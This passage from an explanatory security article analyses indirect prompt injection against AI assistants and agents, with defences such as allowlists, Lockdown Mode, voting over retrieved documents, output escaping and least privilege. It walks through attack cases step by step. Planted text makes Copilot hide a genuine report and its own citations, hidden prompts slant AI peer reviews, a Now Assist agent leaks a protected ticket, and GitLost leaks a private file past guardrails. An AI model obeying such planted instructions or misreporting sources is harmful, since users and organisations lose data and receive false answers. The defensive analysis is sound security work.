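It also leaves the letter-by-letter method partly open. Embrace The Red points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has 36 pages in the record already, enough for every letter and digit. Embrace The Red suggests stopping the model from visiting the same address twice in a session, so that it couldn't send the same character twice. An attacker could get around that too with Radware's numbered links. Ten indexed pages for each position, 60 in all, are enough to send any six-digit code without a repeat visit.

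Any such rule works only where developers apply it. OpenAI introduced an earlier check on addresses in December 2023, but the ChatGPT apps for Mac and iPhone lacked it, according to Embrace The Red.

### Allowed domains and Claude Cowork

A network allowlist is a list of domains that a component's software may contact, enforced outside the model. It blocks requests to a server the attacker has rented, as in the tests by Lan and colleagues. It causes little trouble for a component that needs only a few known sites, but it is very restrictive for one that does general research.

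A list of allowed domains doesn't help if a service on the list will accept data on the attacker's behalf. In January 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files. By default, the agent could contact only a short list of domains, including Anthropic's own service for developers, where anyone with an account can upload files and download them later. Two days after the release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how planted instructions could give the agent the key to an attacker's account on that service. The agent then uploaded the user's files to that account.

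Cowork can run code and send files, but a read-only component with just a fetch tool faces the same problem if an allowed site forwards requests, as Teams and Bing did for Copilot. Google made a more obvious mistake with Antigravity, a programming tool. According to Willison, its default list of allowed sites in November 2025 included a public site where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Google said at the time that it was working on fixes for such leaks.

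Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* had already described the same weakness in Claude's environment for running code, so Anthropic had some warning. Apostol's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the isolated environment it runs in. Rentier Digital's *Claude Cowork Steals Your Files*, on a personal blog, calls the February update only a partial fix.

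### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode goes further by removing most live connections. The company launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT can browse only pages that OpenAI has already cached, so no live browsing request leaves the company's network.

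Using cached copies closes the letter-by-letter channel for browsing, because only OpenAI sees which page ChatGPT chose. Under the public-address rule, ChatGPT still contacts the attacker's server when it opens an indexed page, so the attacker can see the choice too.

The mode makes ChatGPT less useful. Search results may be missing or out of date, and ChatGPT may not display images from the web. Deep Research and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites, are unavailable, and ChatGPT can't download files to analyse. Personal users can also lose live access to connected services. OpenAI recommends the mode for people who handle sensitive data and says most users don't need it. Willison approves of the design because it doesn't rely on an AI system to recognise attacks, but he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined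 attacker.

The setting doesn't block every way to send data out. In workplaces with managed accounts, administrators decide which apps remain available, and a badly chosen app could still leak data. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and users can turn the setting off for a single chat. OpenAI says it can't guarantee that no data will leak.

The mail assistant could use the same principle at a lower cost. Each night, an ordinary program could download the price pages of the company's known suppliers, and the assistant could search those copies without contacting the web. Because the list of pages would be fixed in advance, nothing in the mailbox could influence the requests, and the requests would reveal nothing about the employee's mail. Prices might be a day old, and new suppliers would be missing until someone added them. A supplier could still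 plant text in its price page, and the assistant would read it after the next download.

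## Misreporting: when the harm is in the answer

A supplier that plants text in its price page can change what the assistant tells the employee, even if the assistant reads only nightly copies and so sends the supplier no data. To mislead the employee, the supplier needs only for the assistant to read the text and the employee to believe the answer.

Data theft requires all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, but misreporting requires only exposure to untrusted content. An assistant that summarises public product reviews holds no private data and may have no network access, yet a seller who plants text in a review can still profit if the summary leads shoppers to buy the wrong product. Blocking outgoing traffic does not prevent this, as OpenAI says of Lockdown Mode.

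### Four kinds of misreporting

Suppose the employee asks the mail assistant which suppliers have offered to renew and on what terms. Planted text could make the assistant report something false, such as a price rise that a rival supplier never announced. The employee can discover this by opening the rival's email.

Slanting is harder to catch because every sentence in the answer may be accurate. The assistant describes the rival's late deliveries at length and mentions the attacker's in passing. With omission, the assistant leaves out the rival's offer entirely. The answer then contains no false sentence to check, and the employee would have to search the mailbox to find the missing offer.

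Planted text can also conceal the source of an answer, which makes the other distortions harder to trace. In EchoLeak, for example, the attackers asked the model not to mention the email and, according to Reddy and Gujral, presented this request as a matter of compliance.

### A false warning in Gemini's summaries

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an insertion attack that a researcher reported to 0din, which collects reports of flaws in AI products. The attacker sends an ordinary email with an extra instruction in white text of size zero, which looks like blank space in Gmail. When the recipient opens the email and asks Google's Gemini to summarise it, Gemini receives the hidden text along with the rest. In the demonstration, Gemini ended its summary by warning that someone had compromised the user's Gmail password and giving a phone number to call.

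The warning looked as if it came from Google, but the phone number in it could belong to the attacker. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter would find only harmless-looking text. 0din rated the risk moderate because the user still had to request a summary and act on it.

Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) reports that Google said it had updated its models to recognise such instructions and block phishing links. Blocking links wouldn't stop a warning that contains only a phone number, so stopping that version depends on the model recognising the instruction. Google had already published countermeasures after similar attacks in 2024, but Figueroa found that the technique still worked. According to Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, Google had seen no evidence of real attacks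 using this method.

### A fake sales report in Copilot

An older experiment shows why an instruction can do more than a false statement. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how a document on a shared drive could affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. The assumed attacker was an employee who could save files where colleagues and Copilot would read them. In the paper's example, a sales manager's genuine report shows jacket sales rising by 25% to 65% in three regions and recommends expansion. A saleswoman saves a fake report in which sales fall by the same percentages and the company decides to pull out.

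When the sales director asked about jacket sales, Copilot presented both the genuine report and the fake one, named their authors and linked to each, so the director could see that one of them had to be wrong. The saleswoman then added a sentence to the fake report claiming that it took priority over all other documents. After that, Copilot gave only the false account and did not mention the genuine report. When she added another sentence asking Copilot, for privacy reasons, not to cite the fake report, Copilot left out the link as well.

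The answers printed in the paper combine the fake report's percentages with the genuine report's dollar figures. This could be a copying error, or Copilot may have mixed the two reports, in which case it had not fully suppressed the genuine one.

An attacker could easily delete the evidence, because Copilot searched a stored index of the drive and kept using a planted report for about 42 seconds after its deletion. The link in the answer then led nowhere. With one planted document and 100 genuine ones on the topic, a new planted report took 74 seconds to affect the answers. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured these delays but not how often the attacks succeeded. They mention no fix from Microsoft, and Copilot has changed since 2024, so the experiment doesn't show how it would respond now.

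### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Some researchers who review papers for scientific journals and conferences now ask a language model for help. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors were hiding instructions to these models in their papers. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 examples on the preprint site arXiv, in white or microscopic text. Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked the model to recommend acceptance, and two asked for both. The remaining three told the model which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention. This is a more careful way to slant a review, since one with no criticism might look suspicious.

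Some authors defended the practice as a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules against using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would use an instruction that didn't help the author, such as a request to review a different paper, and all 18 helped the author. The true number may be higher, because authors could hide instructions in the version they submit and remove them before posting the paper publicly.

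An early study, *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025), found that very simple injected instructions could raise a model's acceptance rate to 100%. But many of the models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers, so an attack could raise their rates only slightly.

*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by looking at papers that each model had first scored below 8 out of 10. The researchers gave 12 models 898 conference papers, with and without a hidden request for a positive review. The request was in a doctored font, so a person saw a copyright notice where the software read the instruction. The table shows, for four of the models, how many of the lower-scoring papers then reached 8 or more.

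| Model | NeurIPS 2022 | ICLR 2023 | ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 65.4% | 69.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 63.3% | 71.3% | 63.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The choice of model matters, and a newer model isn't always safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google released in May 2026, did no better than its predecessors. The test included only small models from Google and Anthropic, so the results don't show how those companies' strongest models would behave.

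The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 come from tests of one blunt, widely known instruction placed at the start of each paper. For Gemini 3 Flash, moving the instruction to the end of the ICLR 2023 papers raised the success rate to 87%, and changing the wording had an even larger effect. Li and colleagues didn't try to adapt the instruction to the models on which it rarely worked.

Conference policies differ. Li and colleagues report that ICML 2026 lets reviewers use some language models under certain conditions, while ICLR 2026 treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct.

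### Recommendations planted in memory

Some ordinary companies now try to slant assistants' answers as a form of marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Many of the links were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a ready-made request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

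All 31 were real businesses, and one of them sold security products. They needed little skill, because free software can generate the buttons. Microsoft gives the example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog and weeks later asks the assistant to compare cloud providers. If the attempt worked, the assistant would favour the company in its memory, and the finance chief would have no reason to connect its answer to the button.

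That example is hypothetical. Microsoft counted attempts but didn't measure how many changed an assistant's later answers. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on Copilot.

### How common planted text is, and how often it works

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, along with results from two other search services. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 1,521 promoted something, such as a product, a source or a job candidate, and only 13 tried to extract secrets. The most common aims were to disrupt AI systems and to stop them from reusing a site's content.

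The gap between 1,521 and 13 suggests that people who plant text on the web are far more interested in changing answers than in stealing data. It is weaker evidence about email, because a thief would rather write to a mailbox full of private data than publish a web page, and Khodayari and colleagues didn't search mailboxes. They also looked for typical attack phrases, so they would have missed instructions disguised as routine business.

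They then asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, with each page in four formats. The models followed the planted text in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when software had reduced the page to plain text and 1.1% when the model received the page's HTML, which marks some of the text as hidden. It fell to 0.2% for the raw server response, but many of those pages were too long for the models to process. Commercial models with undisclosed designs complied in 5 of 800 runs.

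These rates are low, and they cover every kind of instruction in the sample, most of which had nothing to do with promotion. The researchers checked by hand whether each model had obeyed, and obedience is easier to judge when a model writes nonsense as instructed than when it praises a product slightly too much.

### Misleading documents before AI

False documents misled people long before assistants existed, and a supplier can lie about its prices in an email that the employee reads directly. One can fairly object that a model that accurately repeats the lie has only done what the employee asked.

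A person who reads an email directly can judge its author from cues such as an unfamiliar address, an overly insistent tone, or a contradiction in the next email. A summary removes most of these cues and states the claim in the same neutral tone as everything else. Microsoft argues that users don't always check an assistant's recommendations as they would a stranger's advice. It offers no measurements, but the Gemini warning depended on users' trust in the assistant, because few people would trust the same warning in an email from an unknown sender.

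Planted instructions also let an attacker change how the assistant treats other people's genuine documents, whereas a false email can normally mislead only through its own text. In the Copilot experiment, the planted sentence changed how the assistant treated somebody else's report. The sales director could have resolved the conflict between the two documents if Copilot had shown it.

A model can also protect its reader by pointing out the planted instruction. In the tests by Khodayari and colleagues, the commercial models did this explicitly in 25% of runs, including some where a person looking at the page would not have seen the instruction. That isn't enough to rely on, and in six runs across all the models, the model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

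### Showing readers where an answer came from

Developers can restore some of the lost cues, for example by making the assistant support each claim with an exact quotation and a link. Ordinary software then compares each quotation with its source, character by character, and rejects any that doesn't match. If planted text makes the model invent a price rise, the software will reject the supporting quotation because no email from the rival contains those words.

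The comparison has to use the text a person would see. Otherwise Gemini's false warning would pass, because it matches the hidden part of the email. For academic papers, Lin suggests comparing the text software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. This should expose white text and the doctored font that Li and colleagues used.

The interface should also show who wrote each source and whether they work for the company. The software has to take this information from the mail system, not the model, since planted text can make a model misattribute a message. The software also has to supply the citations. Copilot's disappeared because the model was responsible for writing them. If the software had listed every document it retrieved, the director would have seen the genuine report even though the answer left it out.

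These measures work best against inserted falsehoods and concealed sources. A list of retrieved documents can help readers notice an omission, but only if retrieval found the document that the answer left out. Slanting is the hardest to expose, because each quotation may be accurate and the reader would have to read all the sources to notice the bias. Researchers don't appear to have measured how often such displays help readers catch planted text, and a busy employee may never open the links.

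### Asking for a second answer

A second model can read the same documents and answer independently. Results from Li and colleagues suggest this would often reveal a problem if the two models came from different companies. GPT-5.4 would usually have kept its low score for a paper that Gemini 3 Flash promoted, but two Gemini models would often have made the same mistake.

Microsoft advises users who see a suspicious recommendation to ask the assistant for its reasons and references. This may expose a planted memory, but the model the attacker has steered also writes the explanation. Asking for the opposite case may work better. In a test by Lin, hidden requests for praise had no effect when the user explicitly asked for a negative review. An employee could ask for the strongest reasons against choosing the recommended supplier.

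If a planted document contains a plausible lie and no instruction, two models may both repeat the lie. A second answer is more informative if it draws on different documents, for example only those written inside the company.

### Answering from each document separately

In a more thorough defence, the model answers the question from each document without seeing the others, and ordinary software combines the answers. A planted document can then corrupt only the answer drawn from it.

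Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, call their version RobustRAG and explain its guarantee with a simple vote. Suppose the software retrieves ten documents, of which *m* are planted. Among the honest ones, let *v*₁ be the number of votes for the leading answer and *v*₂ the number for the runner-up. The attacker can do no worse than add all *m* votes to the runner-up, so the leading answer is certain to win if

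*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *m*.

The result depends on how many honest documents contain the answer. In the table, every honest document that answers the question does so correctly, and every planted document gives the same false answer.

| Planted documents | All honest documents answer | Only three honest documents answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1, correct | 3 to 1, correct |
| 3 | 7 to 3, correct | 3 to 3, tie |
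| 6 | 4 to 6, false | 3 to 6, false |

If six of the ten retrieved documents are planted, the false answer wins even if every honest document is useful. Xiang and colleagues note that a person who had only the same ten documents couldn't answer reliably either. An attacker who can send unlimited email might well reach six, since ordinary retrieval systems don't limit how many of the ten come from one sender. Capping the number of documents from each sender would make this harder.

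Votes are harder to count when answers aren't chosen from a fixed list, because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each keyword, and discards the rare ones. The model then writes a final answer using only the remaining keywords. In tests on models from 2024 and earlier, this reduced the success rate of attacks from over 90% to about 10%. On one set of questions, RobustRAG was 71% accurate without an attack. For 38% of those questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote in a limited number of planted documents.

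*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the model on each document. It forms many small combinations of the retrieved documents, converts each combination into a vector, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of them. When 20% of the documents were planted, attacks succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

The guarantee requires most combinations of documents, not just most documents, to be free of planted text. Ten documents make 45 pairs. If two documents are planted, 28 pairs are clean, but if three are planted, only 21 are, which is less than half. A simple vote can withstand three planted documents if the other seven agree. Tan and colleagues also designed their method for false content, not planted instructions.

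Both methods rely on agreement, which suits questions about well-known facts. But in a mailbox, a supplier's price may appear in only one email. If RobustRAG keeps only keywords that appear in at least two answers, it will discard that price along with any lie, so the defence itself will cause an omission.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a method that fits the mail assistant better. It also answers from each document separately, but then uses another model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. The software keeps the largest group of answers that don't contradict each other, and breaks ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. Offers from two suppliers don't conflict, so it keeps both, but it also keeps a lie that no other document contradicts. The ranking rule would break the 3 to 3 tie, but Xiang and colleagues regard ranking as unreliable because attackers can manipulate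 it. A stranger can do that by writing an email that closely matches the question.

To answer the employee's question about renewals, the software can ask the model for the terms in each email separately and list the results under the senders' addresses, without choosing a winner. A stranger could still lie about their own offer, but their email would never share a context with a rival's, so it couldn't make the model misquote the rival or leave it out. This takes a model call for every email and produces a plain list. If the company has a model turn that list into a polished summary, a planted instruction copied into one of the entries could steer that model too.

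## When other systems act on the output

That summary would at least go to a person, who might notice something odd. Many companies send a model's output straight to other software, which may then pay a bill, close a case or publish a page.

### A digest that pays bills

Suppose the mail assistant now writes a digest each morning that lists the previous day's messages, purchases and bills. A separate expense agent reads the digest, files a claim for each purchase and pays any supplier's bill under $500. The mail assistant has no new tools, and its makers still call it read-only.

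A stranger's email then gets the assistant to list a genuine supplier's $480 bill with the stranger's account number, and the expense agent pays the stranger. Neither the stranger nor the assistant has permission to make payments, but the assistant has the authority to cause them, just as Bob in Miller's example can change a password file because Alice writes whatever he requests.

In general, if component *A* can only read but component *B* acts on what *A* writes, whoever steers *A* has part of *B*'s authority. To see how large a part, let *Y* be the set of outputs that an attacker can make *A* produce, and let *f*(*y*) be what *B* does when it receives output *y*. The attacker can bring about any effect in

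*f*(*Y*) = {*f*(*y*) : *y* ∈ *Y*}.

In the example, this set includes paying any account up to $500, but not raising anyone's salary, which the expense agent can't do. If the agent makes at most three payments a day, the stranger can take up to $1,500 a day. The company can shrink the set by restricting what the assistant may write or by making the agent check what it receives.

Designers can miss the danger if they assess each component separately. Meta's Rule of Two allows the mail assistant to read both untrustworthy text and private data. If the expense agent's makers regard the digest as an internal document, the rule also allows that agent to access sensitive systems and change state. But the stranger's text reaches the expense agent through the digest, so the two components together have all three properties. The company has to apply the rule to the whole chain.

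Automation removes the employee who might have spotted a wrong account number. The best recent models may hardly ever follow planted instructions, which would make the attack less likely, but an attacker may not need to plant any. A fake invoice that the assistant summarises accurately looks the same in the digest as a real one.

### Output that software parses

Some software treats part of the text it receives as code. Suppose the expense system stores suppliers' names in a database and builds each database command by pasting in the name from the digest. An attacker can then plant a "name" that adds another command. This is ordinary SQL injection, except that the text arrives through a model.

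Other destinations may also act on the model's output. A web page may run a script or load an image, as Copilot's chat window did, and a spreadsheet may calculate a cell that begins with an equals sign. The programmer mistakenly trusts the text because the company's own model wrote it. OWASP's 2025 list of risks calls this fault "improper output handling".

Unlike prompt injection, this fault has a reliable fix. The programmer can escape the text, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning at the destination with harmless equivalents. For a database, parameterized queries are enough. Both methods work even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. The code that sends the text to its destination should do the escaping, because text that is safe in a web page may be dangerous in a spreadsheet.

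Escaping can't help where the model is meant to write code. If a component turns an employee's question into a database query, the database has to run the result as a command. Protection then depends on the permissions of the account that runs the query. A read-only account stops a planted query from deleting records, but the query can still read any table the account can open.

### Labels that decide

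A classifier that produces only a label leaves an attacker almost no room for code or stolen data, since a choice between "benign" and "suspicious" carries a single bit. But if software closes every alert that the model marks benign, an intruder may need only a false "benign" label to avoid detection.

Intruders can also write some of the text that a model uses to judge an intrusion, because server logs often record the user names that people type at login and the names of files they create. A customer under review for fraud may have written the order note that the model reads. Authors who hid instructions in their papers were trying to influence a score in the same way. If a conference automatically rejected low-scoring papers, the hidden text could determine whether a paper was rejected before any human reviewer saw it.

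People are more likely to notice some of these errors than others. If the model wrongly marks an alert suspicious, an analyst looks at it and corrects the mistake. If the model wrongly marks it benign, the software closes it and probably nobody looks again. A company can therefore let the model raise an alert's priority but never lower it below the level that fixed rules assign:

final priority = max(priority from rules, priority from model).

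Planted text can then waste the analysts' time but can't hide an alert that the rules raised. However, this restriction removes much of the benefit of automated triage, because the model can't close false alarms.

A label can also determine what another agent sees. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, people report problems and make requests in posts called issues. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that hides issues from an agent unless their authors are sufficiently trusted. A project maintainer can let an issue through by adding an approval label.

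It matters that a maintainer adds this label, because GitHub also lets project owners allow agents to apply labels. If the filter accepted an agent's label as approval, an outsider could steer a sorting agent into approving the outsider's issue. A more powerful agent would then read the issue as trusted text.

### A report that another agent obeys

When one agent passes its findings to another, the second may follow instructions in them. The security firm AppOmni demonstrated this in 2025 with Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI agents for handling IT tickets and other office records.

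ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can use each other for tasks that one can't do alone. By default, agents that a company deploys in the same chat channel join the same team and can discover each other. Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, set up two of the standard agents for an administrator. One could read and summarise tickets, and the other could also create and change records.

Costello then created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's. This user filed a ticket containing a planted request for the contents of a protected ticket and a suggestion to enlist another agent if necessary. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with the new ticket. That agent couldn't change records, so the platform brought in the second, which copied the protected text into the ordinary user's ticket, where the user could read it.

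The second agent ran with the administrator's rights, so every access check passed. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator's role and, where the system could send email, to email data out. AppOmni doesn't report how often the attacks worked, and it sells a product that monitors such agents.

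Costello said the finding "isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior" under certain default settings (The Hacker News, 2025). ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation, so customers have to change the settings themselves. AppOmni advises putting agents with different jobs in separate teams, so that an agent that only reads tickets can't recruit one that edits them. It also recommends supervised mode, in which a user reviews each sensitive action before it happens.

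### GitLost: a private file in a public comment

The output can also go straight onto a public page. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, in preview since February 2026, let a team describe a job in plain English, and a model carries it out whenever a certain event occurs, such as someone assigning an issue. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the designers assumed an agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, so they let it read but not write. The agent can draft a comment, which other software checks and posts after the agent finishes.

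The agent is therefore a read-only component, and the software that posts the comment acts on its output. In July 2026, Noma Security showed how an outsider's issue could exploit this arrangement, and named the attack GitLost. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), Noma's test workflow could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reconstructs the attack from the researchers' public files:

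1. The researchers posted an issue in a public repository. It looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a meeting and contained a short list of requests.
2. One item asked about a file in the public repository. The next asked for the same file from a private repository.
3. The researchers assigned the issue, which started the workflow.
4. The agent read both files and drafted a reply to every item on the list.
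5. The posting software published the reply as a comment that anyone could read, with the private file's text in it.

The private file was a two-line description of Noma's test repository, so the test exposed nothing valuable. But the same method could have published any file the agent could read. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner had shown a similar danger in 2025. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes how they used an issue in a public repository to make an agent reveal private information about its user.

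GitHub had several safeguards against this kind of attack. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an automatic check of each draft for signs of prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the guardrails blocked Noma's request when it stood alone, but allowed it when a linking word made it look like the continuation of an existing task.

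The accounts disagree about which safeguard the linking word bypassed. Expert Insights attributes the refusal to GitHub Copilot's built-in guardrails. mcp.directory says the word got the request past the check on drafts, and the workflow file it reproduces names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Neither reports repeated trials, so it's hard to know how much the word mattered.

The workflow's settings limited the agent to a single comment but did not restrict what the comment could reveal. GitHub (2025) had introduced a scan that blocks passwords and similar credentials in agents' posts to public repositories, but scanning for secrets wouldn't have helped much because a private project description looks like any other prose.

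### Who was at fault

Several developers replied that Noma had caused the leak itself by giving the agent too much access. GitHub's documentation partly supports them. By default, an agent can read only its own repository and public ones, and a team has to supply an extra credential, as Noma did, before the agent can read other private repositories. The researchers also assigned the issue themselves, whereas in a real attack a member of the project or an automatic rule would have to assign it.

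mcp.directory answers that a demonstration has to create the conditions it tests. It also guesses that some organisations use a single broad credential because that is easier than managing one for each repository. This is plausible, though it gives no figures. GitHub's defaults make the mistake worse, because once a team adds a broad credential, the agent can read everything it covers unless the team also sets a list of allowed repositories.

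It is less clear whether a real outsider's issue would have reached the agent. By default, GitHub's filter for public repositories admits only content with "approved" status, such as posts by project members. mcp.directory says the filter was active during the test but doesn't explain how the issue got through. If the researchers posted it from an account with a role in the project, the filter would have approved it. A team whose agent answers the public would have to relax the filter anyway, since outsiders write most of what the agent needs to read.

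### Whether GitHub has fixed it

GitHub had not changed its code when Noma published the attack. mcp.directory reports that the remedy under discussion was a documentation update. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers believed that the flaw couldn't be fixed in code.

Software can't reliably recognise an instruction hidden in ordinary prose, but this particular leak should be easier to prevent because GitHub's software records which repositories are private and which comments are public. In March 2026, GitHub promised controls based on this distinction in the following months.

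Those controls seem to have arrived soon after the disclosure. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a code change from 12 July, added a setting that lets a team opt out of restrictions on moving data from private to public places, which implies that the restrictions otherwise apply. Teams using the product's strict mode can't opt out of all the restrictions at once. GitHub's developers don't mention GitLost in the change or include a test of Noma's attack, so it is only indirect evidence of a fix.

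### What the receiver can check

A system that acts on a model's output needs a rule for how far to trust it. A safe rule is to treat the output as no more trustworthy than the least trusted text in the context that produced it:

trust(output) = min trust(input), taken over everything in the context.

Under this rule, the expense agent should trust the digest no more than it would trust a stranger's email. This is a severe restriction, because a single stranger's message reduces how much the agent can trust every line. If the assistant summarises each email in a separate context, the agent can trust an entry based on a colleague's message as much as it trusts the colleague.

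The expense agent can still use an untrusted digest to find out which bills have arrived, but it should get the payment details from records that the model didn't write. Ordinary software can look up the supplier's bank account in the company's own register and the amount in the purchase order, then check that nobody has already paid. The stranger's account number then never reaches the bank, and the worst the stranger can do through the digest is get a genuine bill paid early or omitted. The set of outputs *Y* is as large as before, but *f*(*Y*) now contains only payments that the company owes.

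GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) applies the same principle to where a comment appears. By default, the software takes the issue's number from GitHub's record of the event that started the workflow, so planted text can't redirect the comment. This wouldn't have stopped GitLost, because the comment appeared on the correct issue and only its contents were wrong.

GitLost meets Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy attack because the person who wrote the issue had no right to read the private repository, but the agent did. If the tool that fetched the file had checked that person's rights, it would have refused the request.

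In the ServiceNow attack, the administrator started the task and was allowed to read the protected ticket. To stop the attack, the platform would have had to record that an ordinary user's text had prompted the request, and then require both people to have access. This check is too strict for the expense agent, which would never pay a supplier's bill because suppliers have no access rights inside the company. Comparing the bill with the register and the purchase order is more practical.

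**Asking a person to approve.** AppOmni recommends human approval for sensitive actions, and mcp.directory recommends it for public comments. GitHub rejects it as a general solution in its specification because waiting for approval defeats the purpose of automation. Anthropic's study of paid testers suggests that approval can also be a weak check. The GitLost comment looked like a helpful answer to a colleague. To see the problem, a reviewer would have needed to know that one of the quoted files was private, so the approval screen should show where each part of a draft came from.

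### A valid label can still be wrong

These checks work best when another record contains the right answer. A supplier register can confirm an account number, but it can't show whether an employee's restaurant bill was for a client or a birthday. "Client entertainment" and "personal" are both valid categories, so software that checks the category can confirm only that it is on the list. An alert marked "benign" passes the same kind of check whether or not an intruder's text produced the label.

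GitHub acknowledges in its specification that an agent may still produce "legitimate-seeming but contextually inappropriate content" after all the checks, and it recommends monitoring and periodic review. Better validation can't remove the problem entirely. Companies use models to choose labels that software can't work out from trusted records, so ordinary software can't confirm every label either.

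A company can have people re-examine a random sample of the model's decisions. If they check a fraction *q* of closed alerts and recognise every false closure they see, the chance that they miss all *k* false closures is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. When they check 5%, that chance is 95% for one false closure, about 60% for ten and about 8% for fifty.

| False closures | Chance that all escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
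| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |

Sampling is therefore useful against someone who submits many small false expenses, but it will usually miss an intruder who needs only one alert closed. For alerts that could indicate a serious intrusion, the company can let the model set the order of review and leave closing them to an analyst.

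## Least authority: limiting what the component can reach

The company could limit what the assistant can open, so that a successful attack exposes little of value. Checks on the assistant's output don't limit what it can read, so a stranger who steers it can still use its access to 40,000 messages and a shared drive.

Saltzer and Schroeder called this principle least privilege in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. Engineers often apply the principle by removing write access, but that is not enough where the danger is a leak, because a read-only component could expose any record it can open.

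Under least privilege, a component can open exactly the records it needs for a task. Access to any other record adds risk without adding usefulness. If the component can open all 40,000 messages in the mailbox but needs only twelve to answer the question about contract renewals, it has unnecessary access to 39,988 of them, or 99.97%.

Large gaps between the permissions granted and the permissions used are common. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a security vendor's analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions.

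### Whose rights the component uses

When the assistant opens a message, the mail server checks the rights of the account the assistant is using. The simplest option for a developer is a service account, which belongs to the software and can read every user's mail. If the company has 500 employees with mailboxes of similar size, that account can open 20 million messages, and something other than the mail server has to stop one employee from reading another's mail. Quarkslab's medical assistant worked this way before it was fixed, and the model chose which patient's record to fetch.

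Models make this kind of decision badly even when nobody is attacking them. Zhao and Lin (2026), in *DEPUTYBENCH*, gave 11 model configurations 100 office tasks in which the agent had wider access than the person asking. Each task had two versions with the same request, but company records showed that the person was entitled to the result in one and not in the other. A model passed a pair only if it finished the permitted version and did no harm in the forbidden one. The best model passed 59.8% of the pairs.

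Most of the violations were reads. In 78.3% of them, the agent opened a protected record before finding out whether it was allowed to. In one example, an agent that had to pay an invoice fetched the recipient's confidential bank details at the same time as the payment policy. It then learned that the recipient had failed verification and correctly refused to pay, but it had already read the details.

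Zhao and Lin used earlier model runs to pick difficult tasks, so 59.8% probably understates how well these models would do on ordinary office work. On 12 separate tasks with restricted records, four models at first passed between 30.6% and 86.1% of the pairs. When the researchers named the necessary checks, without giving the results, all four passed at least 97.2%. However, none of these tests included planted text, and a company has little reason to rely on the model's judgement when ordinary software can withhold the record.

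The usual improvement is to run the component with the user's rights. OWASP's 2025 guidance, summarised in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026), recommends this for tools and also recommends giving them the minimum scope. Running tools with the user's rights stops employees from reading each other's mail through the assistant. It doesn't stop an attack by a stranger, because an attacker with few rights can still plant instructions in a document the user is free to open, as *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes.

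The second half of the advice leads to rights for a single task.

| Rights in use | Messages the assistant can open | Can it show one employee another's mail? |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | 20,000,000 | Yes, unless other software prevents it |
| The user's full rights | 40,000 | No |
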